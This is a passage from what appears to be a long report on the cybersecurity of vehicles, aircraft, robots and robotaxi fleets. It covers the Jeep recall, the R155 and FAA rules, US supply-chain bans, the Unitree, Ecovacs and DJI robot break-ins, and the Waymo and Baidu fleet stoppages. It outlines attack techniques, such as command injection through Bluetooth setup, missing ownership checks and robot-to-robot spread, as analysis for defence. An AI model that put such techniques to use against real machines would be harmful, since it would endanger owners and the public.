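False alarms are the bigger obstacle. In 2016, Kyong-Tak Cho and Kang Shin of the University of Michigan reported a false-alarm rate of 0.055% for a detector that recognises units by their clocks. A replay filter for small networked devices, also cited by Krishnamoorthy and Nandha, wrongly rejected 0.166% of 100,000 genuine message numbers in a simulation. The two tests measured different things, and neither figure comes from a fleet on the road. But a car that sends 1,000 messages a second and is driven for an hour a day would give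 a detector 3.6 million messages to check daily. If those error rates applied to individual messages, the detector would raise about 2,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day.

| False alarms per message | Per car per day | Per day in a fleet of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.166% | 5,976 | About 6 billion |
| 0.055% | 1,980 | About 2 billion |
| One in a million | 3.6 | 3.6 million |
| One in a billion | 0.0036 | 3,600 |

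Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, the manufacturer would get 3,600 false alarms a day. If attackers struck ten cars in a day and the detector caught all ten, only about one alarm in 360 would be real.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious messages before raising an alarm. At an error rate of 0.055%, three independent errors in a row would occur about 1.7 times in ten billion. Real errors aren't independent, though, because a failing sensor or a cold morning can make a long series of messages look strange.

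How a car responds to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. A detector can destroy a suspicious message before other units accept it, but a false alarm then removes a genuine command. A car can usually cope with losing one message, since the next often follows within a fraction of a second. Disconnecting a whole unit is riskier, and Serag and colleagues point out that silencing the brake unit to protect the infotainment system makes no sense. For most alarms, a manufacturer will probably record the event and investigate later, which helps future drivers more than the person driving at the time.

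Attackers can also adapt to detectors that identify units by their timing or voltage. An intruder who controls when a compromised unit sends messages can imitate another unit's clock. Two compromised units that transmit at the same moment can distort a third unit's voltage pattern, and if they do this while the detector is learning, the detector will accept the distorted pattern as normal. A compromised brake unit that sends plausible but false readings is harder to catch, because its timing and voltage are genuine. To spot the false readings, the detector would need a model of how the whole car should be moving.

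### Mechanical links and human override

Some of the most effective protection in the earlier cases came from people taking manual control, which an attacker on the network could not block by forging messages. Pilots of a 737 with a Bus Driver implant could disengage the autopilot and fly the plane using its mechanical control cables. A safety pilot kept the spoofed helicopter drone from crashing, and Ukrainian crews restored power by closing circuit breakers by hand.

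A mechanical link protects only if no computer can undo its effect. In most cars with a conventional braking system, the pedal pushes fluid towards the brakes, but the anti-lock unit has valves that can release the pressure. In 2010, researchers used that unit to keep the brakes from working while the driver pressed the pedal. A handbrake with its own cable would still have worked, but many newer cars have an electronic one instead.

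Steering gives the driver a better chance as long as a shaft connects the wheel to the front axle. The power-steering motor can pull against the driver, so engineers have to limit its force to what a person can overcome. They also have to allow for reaction time. If a false command pushes a car sideways with an acceleration *a*, the car moves a distance *s* in

*t* = √(2 × *s* / *a*).

A car accelerating sideways at 3 metres per second squared moves one metre in about 0.8 seconds, enough to leave its lane in many cases. A surprised driver often needs a second or more to respond. Limits inside the steering unit therefore have to restrict the movement before the driver can react, like those that stopped the researchers from turning the Jeep's wheel at speed until they bypassed some of the limits. Cars with full steer-by-wire, such as Tesla's Cybertruck, have no shaft connecting the steering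 wheel to the road wheels, so their safety depends on duplicate motors, sensors and power supplies. These duplicates keep the steering working if a part breaks, but they don't protect against a false command that all of them accept.

A physical switch, like the key on the safety controllers at the Saudi petrochemical plant, can also block dangerous changes without anyone having to react in time. But engineers have to turn it to the programming position for maintenance, and it gives no protection until someone turns it back.

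## Recalls, type approval and other rules

All these defences cost money, and when researchers stopped the Jeep in 2015, no major car market required manufacturers to have any of them. US officials could only use ordinary safety law, which deals with dangers after they are discovered. Since then, Europe and parts of Asia have begun to require evidence of security before a model goes on sale.

### The 2015 recall

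No authority ordered Fiat Chrysler to recall its cars. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, that it was acting voluntarily and had not determined that the flaw was a legal defect. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls* mentions a $105 million penalty from the same month as the recall, but that penalty came from an existing dispute with the regulator over the company's failures in 23 earlier recalls, not from the hack.

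Charlie Miller said that he and Chris Valasek first contacted Fiat Chrysler in October 2014. The company put new software on its website on 16 July 2015, five days before the WIRED article. Sprint closed the open port on 22 July. Fiat Chrysler announced the recall the next day and planned to start writing to owners in late August. Each owner got the software on a USB drive.

Fiat Chrysler stressed in its filing that exploiting the flaw took technical knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. The researchers needed these to develop the attack, but once it was ready, they could use it without touching the car.

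Sprint's block made the software less urgent but not unnecessary. NHTSA warned that the block might not cover every vehicle and did nothing about other ways in, according to Automotive Fleet. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) records how slowly the software spread:

| Company's report | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 37.9% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68.3% |
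| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80.1% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96.0% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

The final share is very high for a US recall, though "remedied" also covers vehicles that needed no repair after inspection and those that went back into stock. The company gave no reason for the jump of 225,000 in the third quarter of 2016, a year after the first letters.

NHTSA opened an inquiry the day after the recall to check that the remedy worked and that no other models had the same weakness. The company also recalled 7,810 Jeep Renegades in August. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) lists 30 complaints from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the WIRED article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, and the investigators confirmed none. They closed the inquiry on 5 January 2016, concluding that the remedies appeared to have removed the flaws that could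 let a remote attacker affect vehicle control. About a third of the vehicles still lacked the new software, so this conclusion depended heavily on a change a phone company had made to its own network.

The recall repaired one flaw but did not change the car's wiring. CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public notice about the flaw, called updates "necessary but insufficient" and urged manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote communications. NHTSA had no rule it could use to require this isolation.

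### What a carmaker has to show under R155

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. Europe and many other places use type approval, in which an authority examines a model before it goes on sale. A UN forum for vehicle rules added cybersecurity to that examination in June 2020. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, sets two requirements for carmakers.

First, the company needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding risks, testing vehicles, overseeing suppliers and responding to attacks. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the company no longer meets the requirements. The company must also keep monitoring its vehicles after sale and be able to analyse attempted attacks from vehicle data and logs. If this monitoring works, investigators will have evidence that today's crash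 recorders don't keep.

Second, each vehicle type needs its own approval. The manufacturer assesses the risks to that model, including those from outside systems such as the backend, and documents how it has dealt with them. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the assessment rated high. It must refuse approval if the assessment is incomplete, the protection is out of proportion to the risk, or the manufacturer has not tested enough.

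This method is good at catching a company that hasn't done what it wrote down, but weaker against a risk that nobody recorded, such as a dealer website that opens an account for anyone who asks. The regulation is also vague about the speed of repairs, requiring manufacturers to deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe".

A companion regulation, R156, covers software updates. The manufacturer has to know which software each vehicle contains, protect updates against tampering and check whether an update changes anything the authority approved. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes that both regulations rely on audits and interviews, unlike conventional vehicle rules.

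Most companies prepare for R155 with ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in 2021. It sets out a method for assessing risk and doesn't prescribe particular technology. Applied to a remote unlock command, the method goes roughly like this:

1. The engineers name what needs protection (the unlock command) and the harm if it fails (a thief empties the car).
2. They work out how an attacker could cause that harm, for example by taking over the owner's account.
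3. They rate the harm to road users in four categories: safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy.
4. They rate how feasible the attack is, combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The four categories concern road users, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one car can get the same rating as a flaw that lets an attacker into a million in one night. The standard allows manufacturers to add a category for scale but does not require it.

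### Where the rules apply

In the EU, R155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Great Britain followed for new types on 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Newsfile reported that when the UN forum adopted the regulations, Japan planned to apply them as soon as they entered into force and South Korea chose to introduce them in stages. According to Resillion's *What is UN 155?*, the United States and China have not signed up to R155. China's own mandatory standard has applied to new types since January 2026.

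The US has only voluntary cybersecurity guidance for carmakers. NHTSA's best practices, last revised in 2022, recommend much of what R155 requires, including risk assessments and layers of protection. Two senators introduced a bill for binding standards in the week of the Jeep article, but Congress never passed it. NHTSA can still demand a recall if a flaw creates an unreasonable risk to safety. That power is better suited to a flaw in the brakes than to one that lets a stranger see a year of a Subaru's location history.

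### Withdrawn models, and flaws that remain

The clearest effect of R155 so far is that carmakers stopped selling some older models. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 but went on building it for other markets. Volkswagen dropped its small Up because, its brand chief said, the car would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, which was too expensive. Both models were near the end of their lives, so the rule probably hastened their withdrawal more than it caused it. It also did not make the Macans and Ups already on the road more secure.

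These withdrawals show that the rule has an effect, but they don't show that the cars that passed are hard to break into. In July 2025, the company whose researchers had attacked the Nissan Leaf disclosed four Bluetooth flaws in software used in Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Škoda head units. The software's supplier had issued a fix in September 2024, but some carmakers had not yet passed it on to their cars. By then, R155 covered every new car in the EU and required manufacturers to manage this kind of dependence on suppliers. The researchers got into the head units but did not show that they could reach the steering.

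A certificate also doesn't guarantee that a company's online services are secure. Volkswagen was selling newly approved models in Europe when the location data of about 800,000 of its group's electric cars was found to be exposed. Kia had launched new models there before anyone noticed that its US dealer site let strangers take over cars. The Kia case suggests that good processes in one region may not carry over to another. It isn't a failure of European approval, because R155 doesn't apply in the United States.

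R155 is also harder to enforce once a model goes out of production. Under the regulation, a manufacturer's system should cover a model until the last one leaves the road, which could take decades. An authority can punish neglect by withdrawing approval, but this has little effect once the company has stopped making the car. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists a request to the UN forum for guidance on the legal basis of duties that continue after production ends.

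To get firmer evidence that approval works, researchers would have to attack approved and older versions of the same models with equal effort and compare how far they got. The contests and audits so far don't allow this comparison.

### Aircraft: case by case in the United States

Aviation authorities have long approved each aircraft design before it flies, so they could add security to an existing review. The main method is DO-326A, an industry specification from 2014. Under it, the manufacturer decides which systems to assess, identifies how deliberate interference could endanger the aircraft, adds protection in proportion to that danger, and produces evidence that the protection works. The EU aviation safety agency's certification rules for large aircraft have included this kind of assessment since 2021.

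In the United States, the FAA still relies on special conditions, which are extra requirements for a single design with a feature that the ordinary rules don't adequately cover. According to GAO, the applicant writes a risk assessment, the FAA's engineers examine the architecture, and the applicant tests the protections on a prototype under FAA-approved plans. If security depends on the airline's actions, the airline must also run a network security programme for the aircraft.

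The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed in August 2024 to replace this with general standards. They would cover airplanes with more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds, as well as engines and propellers, according to Flying's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft*. The light aircraft in CISA's 2019 warning about CAN would therefore mostly fall outside the standards.

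Two years later, in mid-July 2026, GAO still described the rule as a proposal. As of 1 June, the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House budget office, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). Meanwhile, the FAA kept issuing special conditions, including two sets published in June, one for Honeywell's changes to the Boeing 757-200 and one for the Dassault Falcon 900EX. The Falcon set also covers unauthorised access during maintenance, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet*.

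Special conditions cover novel or unusual features, which leaves out the ARINC 429 link that Bus Driver overpowered, because it dates from the 1970s. For aircraft already in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, an order that owners must carry out and the nearest thing aviation has to a compulsory recall. In February 2026 it issued one for certain Bombardier jets, requiring locks on network interfaces to keep out unauthorised users (National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) gives the history). These locks are similar to the epoxy resin that Bus Driver recommended for connectors, so the FAA could issue a similar directive for the 737 if it decides that the danger justifies one.

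As well as regulating aircraft, the EU requires aviation organisations to manage information security, assess risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. These rules, known as Part-IS, have applied to designers, manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 2026.

GAO compared procedures with standards and concluded that the FAA's special conditions and proposed rule together match the main practices for reducing cyber risk. That comparison assessed only the paperwork. As with R155, there are no public results from attempts to break into an aircraft certified this way.

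### When the manufacturer is the risk

R155 relies on the manufacturer to defend its vehicles. The company monitors the fleet, holds the signing keys and sends the repairs. If the company misused that access, or a government forced it to, the attacker would already control the monitoring, the keys and the repairs.

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, investigated this in 2025. It tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong could receive software over the air but the VDL could not. Yutong also had access, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls its bus's battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that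 Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection.

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible" because nothing connects the telematics unit to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It added that operators must approve updates, which affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). The Danish operator Movia took a similar view, telling the Associated Press that Norwegian advisers had presented findings showing that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control (report carried by Newsday).

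Ruter and Yutong disagree partly about what "control" means. Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the buses remotely, but is concerned that someone could switch them off. That would be level 3 on the scale of outcomes, or level 4 if one command stopped the fleet. They also disagree about the facts, because a link to the power supply is hard to reconcile with Yutong's account of what updates can affect. Ruter said that someone could stop a bus but did not report stopping one, so its test is good evidence of access and weaker evidence of what someone could do with it.

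It is also poor evidence about Chinese vehicles in particular. The two buses differed in age as well as origin, and Sustainable Bus points out that a new Mercedes coach can also receive updates over the air. According to Movia, the advisers said the same problem affects all vehicles with such electronics.

Ruter's remedy was to fit a firewall between the bus and its manufacturer and delay incoming updates until its own staff had looked at them. This was possible because the Yutong has only one route from its critical systems to the outside. Britain chose a simpler method for its roughly 600 Yutong buses, which is to have garages install the updates by hand. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises the transport secretary's view that this keeps the risk under control. Both methods delay urgent software fixes as well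 as hostile updates.

### The US ban on Chinese and Russian technology

The United States went further and excluded suppliers by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a Commerce Department rule, argues that China and Russia can compel companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with their intelligence services. Those governments could then use access to a car's software to collect data or manipulate vehicles remotely.

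The rule covers hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and software that drives it without a person. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Manufacturers with a sufficient link to China or Russia may not sell new connected cars with such technology, even if they build them in America.

The bureau first considered covering more systems, but it left out vehicle operating systems, driver assistance and battery management after companies asked for a narrower rule. The final rule also applies only to passenger vehicles, so it would not have covered a bus like the one in Oslo. The Record reported that the department promised a separate rule for trucks and buses.

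The main US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, supported the rule's aim but warned in its *Statement on Final Commerce Department Connected Vehicles Rule* (2025) that changing such a complex supply chain "can't happen overnight". Parts suppliers, whose software teams are spread around the world, asked whether a single line of code from a Chinese colleague would count. Ford had a different problem because it writes the software for its Lincoln Nautilus in the United States but installs it in China. *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the licensing process as opaque because the Commerce Department publishes neither applications nor decisions.

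The Chinese company Geely owns majority stakes in two Swedish brands, Volvo Cars and Polestar. Mannes and Shepardson reported in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* that the department gave Volvo an authorisation but refused one to Polestar, which must stop selling in the United States from model year 2027. There may be a sound security reason for treating them differently, but outsiders can't check it. Bea (2026) found in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* that the rule was still keeping several models off the market on 1 December.

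Some senators want to go further. A bill that a Senate committee advanced in July 2026 could ban cars from any manufacturer more than 15% owned by Chinese entities. That could include Mercedes-Benz, because two Chinese investors together own almost a fifth of it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wants the bill narrowed. Li (2026) explains the dispute in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*. China, by contrast, will require new cars with driver assistance to support remote management, as Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*.

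The bureau bases its case on what China and Russia could make a company do, rather than on evidence that a carmaker has done it. That is a reasonable basis for a precaution, because a government planning sabotage would leave its access unused until it needed it. But the ban doesn't stop outsiders from breaking into a permitted company's servers, and the worst flaws found in the backend audits were at brands such as Kia and Subaru.

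### Robots and driverless vehicles

No single law covers every machine that takes commands over a network. In the EU, a warehouse robot will come under two new ones. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that connecting a machine to another device does not create a dangerous situation and that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products more generally, requires manufacturers to sell them without known exploitable flaws and normally to provide security updates for at least five years. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a far more exact deadline than R155's "reasonable timeframe".

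The Act exempts certified aircraft and vehicles that need type approval, because they have their own rules. A driverless taxi in the EU therefore comes under R155 and separate approval rules for automated driving.

| Machine | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars | R155 and R156 | Recalls, voluntary guidance, ban on some Chinese and Russian technology |
| Driverless taxis | R155, R156 and approval of the driving system | The same, plus state permits |
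| Factory and warehouse robots | Machinery Regulation from January 2027, Cyber Resilience Act in full from December 2027 | No equivalent federal product rule |
| Large airliners | Security assessment at certification, Part-IS | Special conditions, general rule still proposed in July 2026 |

California asks companies that want to deploy driverless cars to certify for themselves that the vehicles meet industry standards for resisting intrusions and false commands. None of the rules in the table explicitly limits how many vehicles one account may command at once, although driverless fleets need that limit more than the other machines discussed here.

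## Break-ins to robots, drones and driverless fleets

Like a connected car, a robot usually has a phone app, a backend, a short-range radio for setup and a channel for software updates. Intruders have broken into robot dogs, humanoids and vacuum cleaners through this ordinary software, without having to deceive the learned model that steers some of these machines.

Researchers have studied Unitree most closely, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid robots at unusually low prices. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, says this is because researchers can obtain and afford its robots. The long list of flaws found in Unitree robots is therefore not evidence that other makes are safer.

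### A hidden connection in a robot dog

In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Unitree Go1, a robot dog costing less than $4,000, contained a remote-access service that its documentation didn't mention. The service started whenever the robot did and, once connected to the internet, opened a tunnel, a private connection that gets through the owner's firewall because the robot opens it from the inside. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, explains that anyone with a valid access key could use the tunnel to take complete control of the robot and reach other devices on the same network.

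The researchers used such a key to open a robot's control page and live camera without logging in. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were active when the researchers looked, so an intruder could have controlled only those two at that time.

Unitree received a warning on Twitter in December 2023, when the researchers only suspected a backdoor. It revoked the key two days after they published their findings in 2025. AHA! still advises owners to disable the service, because the company could issue another key. Makris and Finisterre couldn't tell whether Unitree had planned secret access or had left in an unfinished product. An unfinished payment page for the tunnel fits the second explanation, but an intruder with the key could have done the same things in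 either case.

### A Bluetooth flaw that robots could pass on

The owner of a new robot connects it to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on this step that affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids. All these robots had the same built-in encryption keys, which Makris had made public in July. Anyone with the keys could pass the robot's login check. The robot then inserted the network name and password into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could hide commands in them that the robot would run with full privileges.

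The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also install software that sent out data and stopped the owner from updating the robot. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) states that every Go2, B2, G1 and H1 running the firmware of the time had the flaw, but does not give the number of machines affected.

An infected Unitree robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them, and the attacker could walk it towards them. How far the infection would spread depends on how many other robots each infected one infects before somebody cleans it. If the average is two, the tenth round of infections alone adds about a thousand robots, but if it is below one, the outbreak dies out. A robot that works alone in a laboratory has no others to infect, whereas a warehouse with dozens of them could support an outbreak.

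The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, and then it stopped replying. On 29 September, after the attack became public, it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not remove the flaw. Makris says that before publication he also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but they ignored him.

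### The G1 a year later

By the following summer, Unitree had replaced the G1's single shared key with a separate key for each robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on this $20,000 humanoid and took full control of it without a cable. The robot would give any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. But the cloud decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that account owned the robot. Kia's dealer site had the same authorisation failure.

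Laflamme used the key to make the robot join his Wi-Fi hotspot. He then exploited a memory error in its Bluetooth program, similar to the one Checkoway and colleagues had found in a car's telematics unit. An intruder with this access could watch and listen through the robot, alter its movements and switch off its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds, so it could injure someone if its collision detection were off. Laflamme also showed that one infected G1 could attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in the same room.

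Unitree handled this report much better than the earlier ones. It added the missing ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The errors in the robot itself were harder to repair. As of late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them. Owners could also still recover the key to their own robot. Someone who stole an owner's login could presumably recover the key too, and one login may cover every robot in a warehouse.

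Updates are also a weak point. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reported in February that Unitree protected firmware updates for all its current robots with key material that an attacker could recover. An attacker could therefore alter an update that the robot would still trust, although nobody had yet publicly shown a way to get an altered update into the update process. Signed firmware, which Tesla introduced after the 2016 break-in, would prevent the robot from accepting altered updates.

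### Vacuum cleaners under a stranger's control

Hostile outsiders have already taken over household robots. Within one week in May 2024, they hijacked at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners, in Minnesota, California and Texas, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Nobody has established the total. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) describes how Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like fragments of a voice and saw in the app that a stranger was using the camera and the remote control. Like the operators at Maroochy and in Austin, he assumed at first it was a fault. He changed the password and restarted the machine, but the intruder came back.

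Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. That doesn't fully explain the hijackings, because the camera and remote control also required a PIN. Researchers had shown in 2023 that only the phone app checked this PIN, so an intruder could skip it by altering the app. Subaru's administration site had the same flaw, because only the visitor's browser enforced its second login step.

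Some of the same researchers later found that the vacuums and their base stations communicated over Wi-Fi using keys that anyone could work out from the serial number. The base stations also accepted new firmware without verifying it. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* lists seven affected models or product lines. Ecovacs had fixes for all seven by July 2025 and sent the fixes to owners' machines. CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

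The largest case was an accident. Sammy Azdoufal, in Barcelona, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work out how the app communicated with DJI's servers, then connected to them with his own vacuum's access token. According to DroneXL (2026), about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded.

Each message a vacuum sent to the central server had a label called a topic, and apps subscribed to the topics they needed. DJI's server checked that subscribers had a valid token, but not which topics they were entitled to. Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. He could see where machines were, draw floor plans of strangers' homes, and access live camera and microphone feeds. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the traffic, but encryption didn't help when the server itself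 sent messages to the wrong person.

DroneXL also reports that Azdoufal drove strangers' vacuums, but the technical details it gives are all about reading data. Those details show that he reached level 1 on the scale of outcomes in thousands of homes at once. If the server accepted commands as freely as it gave out messages, an intruder could have reached level 4.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the flaw during an internal review in late January 2026 and has no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. Shortly after DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the flaw, Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him. The first patch, on 8 February, had not reached all of DJI's servers, and a second followed on 10 February. Owners did not have to do anything. DJI's statement also lists three security certifications for the Romo,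 which suggests that a product's certification may be weak evidence that the servers behind it are secure.

Commercial robots have had this weakness too. In August 2025, a researcher who goes by BobDaHacker reported that Pudu, a Chinese maker of robots that carry food and other goods, checked whether users had a valid login but not whether the robot was theirs. An intruder could have sent restaurant robots to the wrong table or cancelled their tasks. The more serious findings about DJI's drones have concerned the aircraft themselves. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre described 16 flaws and used them to crash a drone in flight. An attacker could trigger 14 of the flaws through the operator's phone.

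### Advice and remote driving

Driverless taxis get help from people in offices. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and his office published the results in *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026). Waymo, the largest US operator, had about 70 support agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines, and no other company in the inquiry used staff abroad, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

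Waymo has too few remote agents to watch every car, and says they don't try to. A car requests help when its software can't reliably tell, for example, whether a lane is closed. An agent looks at the camera images and answers, but has no steering wheel to drive the car with. The software compares the answer with what its own sensors detect, and may reject it.

Staff at some other companies can drive the cars remotely. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, remote staff at Waymo and Zoox give the cars advice, while those at Baidu and WeRide in China can operate them directly. Vay's remote drivers in Las Vegas drive the car only to deliver it empty to a customer, who then drives it, and to collect it afterwards. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Aurora told the senator that its design does not allow remote operation.

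Delay is one reason to have remote agents advise a car rather than drive it. Waymo (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 30 mph, a car would travel about 6.7 metres in the time it takes to send video to an agent in Manila and receive a command back, plus whatever distance it covered while the agent reacted.

The design also determines what an intruder could do with a hijacked support session:

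| What staff can do | Examples | What an intruder could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give advice | Waymo, Zoox | Describe a closed lane as open, suggest a bad route, leave the car waiting | The car can reject the advice |
| Move a stopped car slowly | Waymo's US event response team | Push the car forward at 2 mph | The speed limit and the small number of staff with the tool |
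| Drive the car | Baidu, WeRide, Vay | Steer, accelerate and brake | On-board collision checks, if the car has them |

Particle News, citing Waymo's letter to Markey, reports that the company intends the 2 mph tool for rare situations. Even at that speed, a car covers its own length in five or six seconds, far enough to leave it across a tram line.

Markey's first letter warned that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). That overstates the risk if a company's staff can only advise its cars, because an intruder would have to wait for a car to request help, then send advice that the car accepted. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but no outsider has published a test in which a remote agent deliberately gives false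 advice. The systems that dispatch the fleet would be a better target than a support desk, since they can send orders to every car without waiting for a request.

### When a fleet stops by itself

Two stoppages suggest what such an order might do. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road for answers.

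A queue like this can form very suddenly. If *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *s*, the number waiting after *t* minutes is

backlog = (*a* − *s*) × *t*.

Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If requests arrive at 19 a minute, no lasting backlog forms. If they arrive at 30 a minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. The same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, perhaps because requests stayed within the staff's capacity. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

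Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the outage, according to Frances Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some evidently stopped more than once. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is based on the number of stoppages. People had to go and move a car in at least 63 cases, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, one of them delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. Mobile networks also failed that evening, and Waymo has not published figures that separate cars waiting for an answer from cars that had lost their connection.

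On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers could not get out for up to two hours. Drivers ran into several of the stationary cars, though nobody reported injuries. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), which doesn't identify the part that failed. China then stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles and told local governments to review safety, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

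The two stoppages show that one shared cause can halt a hundred cars or several hundred, and that this disrupts the city even if every car has behaved safely by its own rules. No evidence suggests that an attacker caused either one, so they don't show how hard it would be to break into Waymo's or Baidu's servers, or that anyone could steer a fleet. Stopping is the easiest thing to force on a driverless car, because the car is designed to stop when it is unsure or gets no answer. An attacker could stop cars by overloading or disconnecting the support desk, without forging any commands.

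A deliberate stoppage could do more harm than Waymo's did. Waymo was still able to tell its cars to pull over and to bring them back to the depots in waves, but an intruder who controlled the dispatch servers could choose the worst hour and block the recovery.

Waymo's remedy lets the company tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting human confirmation. This removes the queue of requests, but one false message could cancel that human check for every car in the city. The cars would still treat the junctions as four-way stops.

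### What changes when nobody is driving

Most of these weaknesses have a close relative among cars:

| Weakness | In cars | In robots |
|---|---|---|
| The same key in many machines | KARR anti-theft device | Four Unitree models in 2025 |
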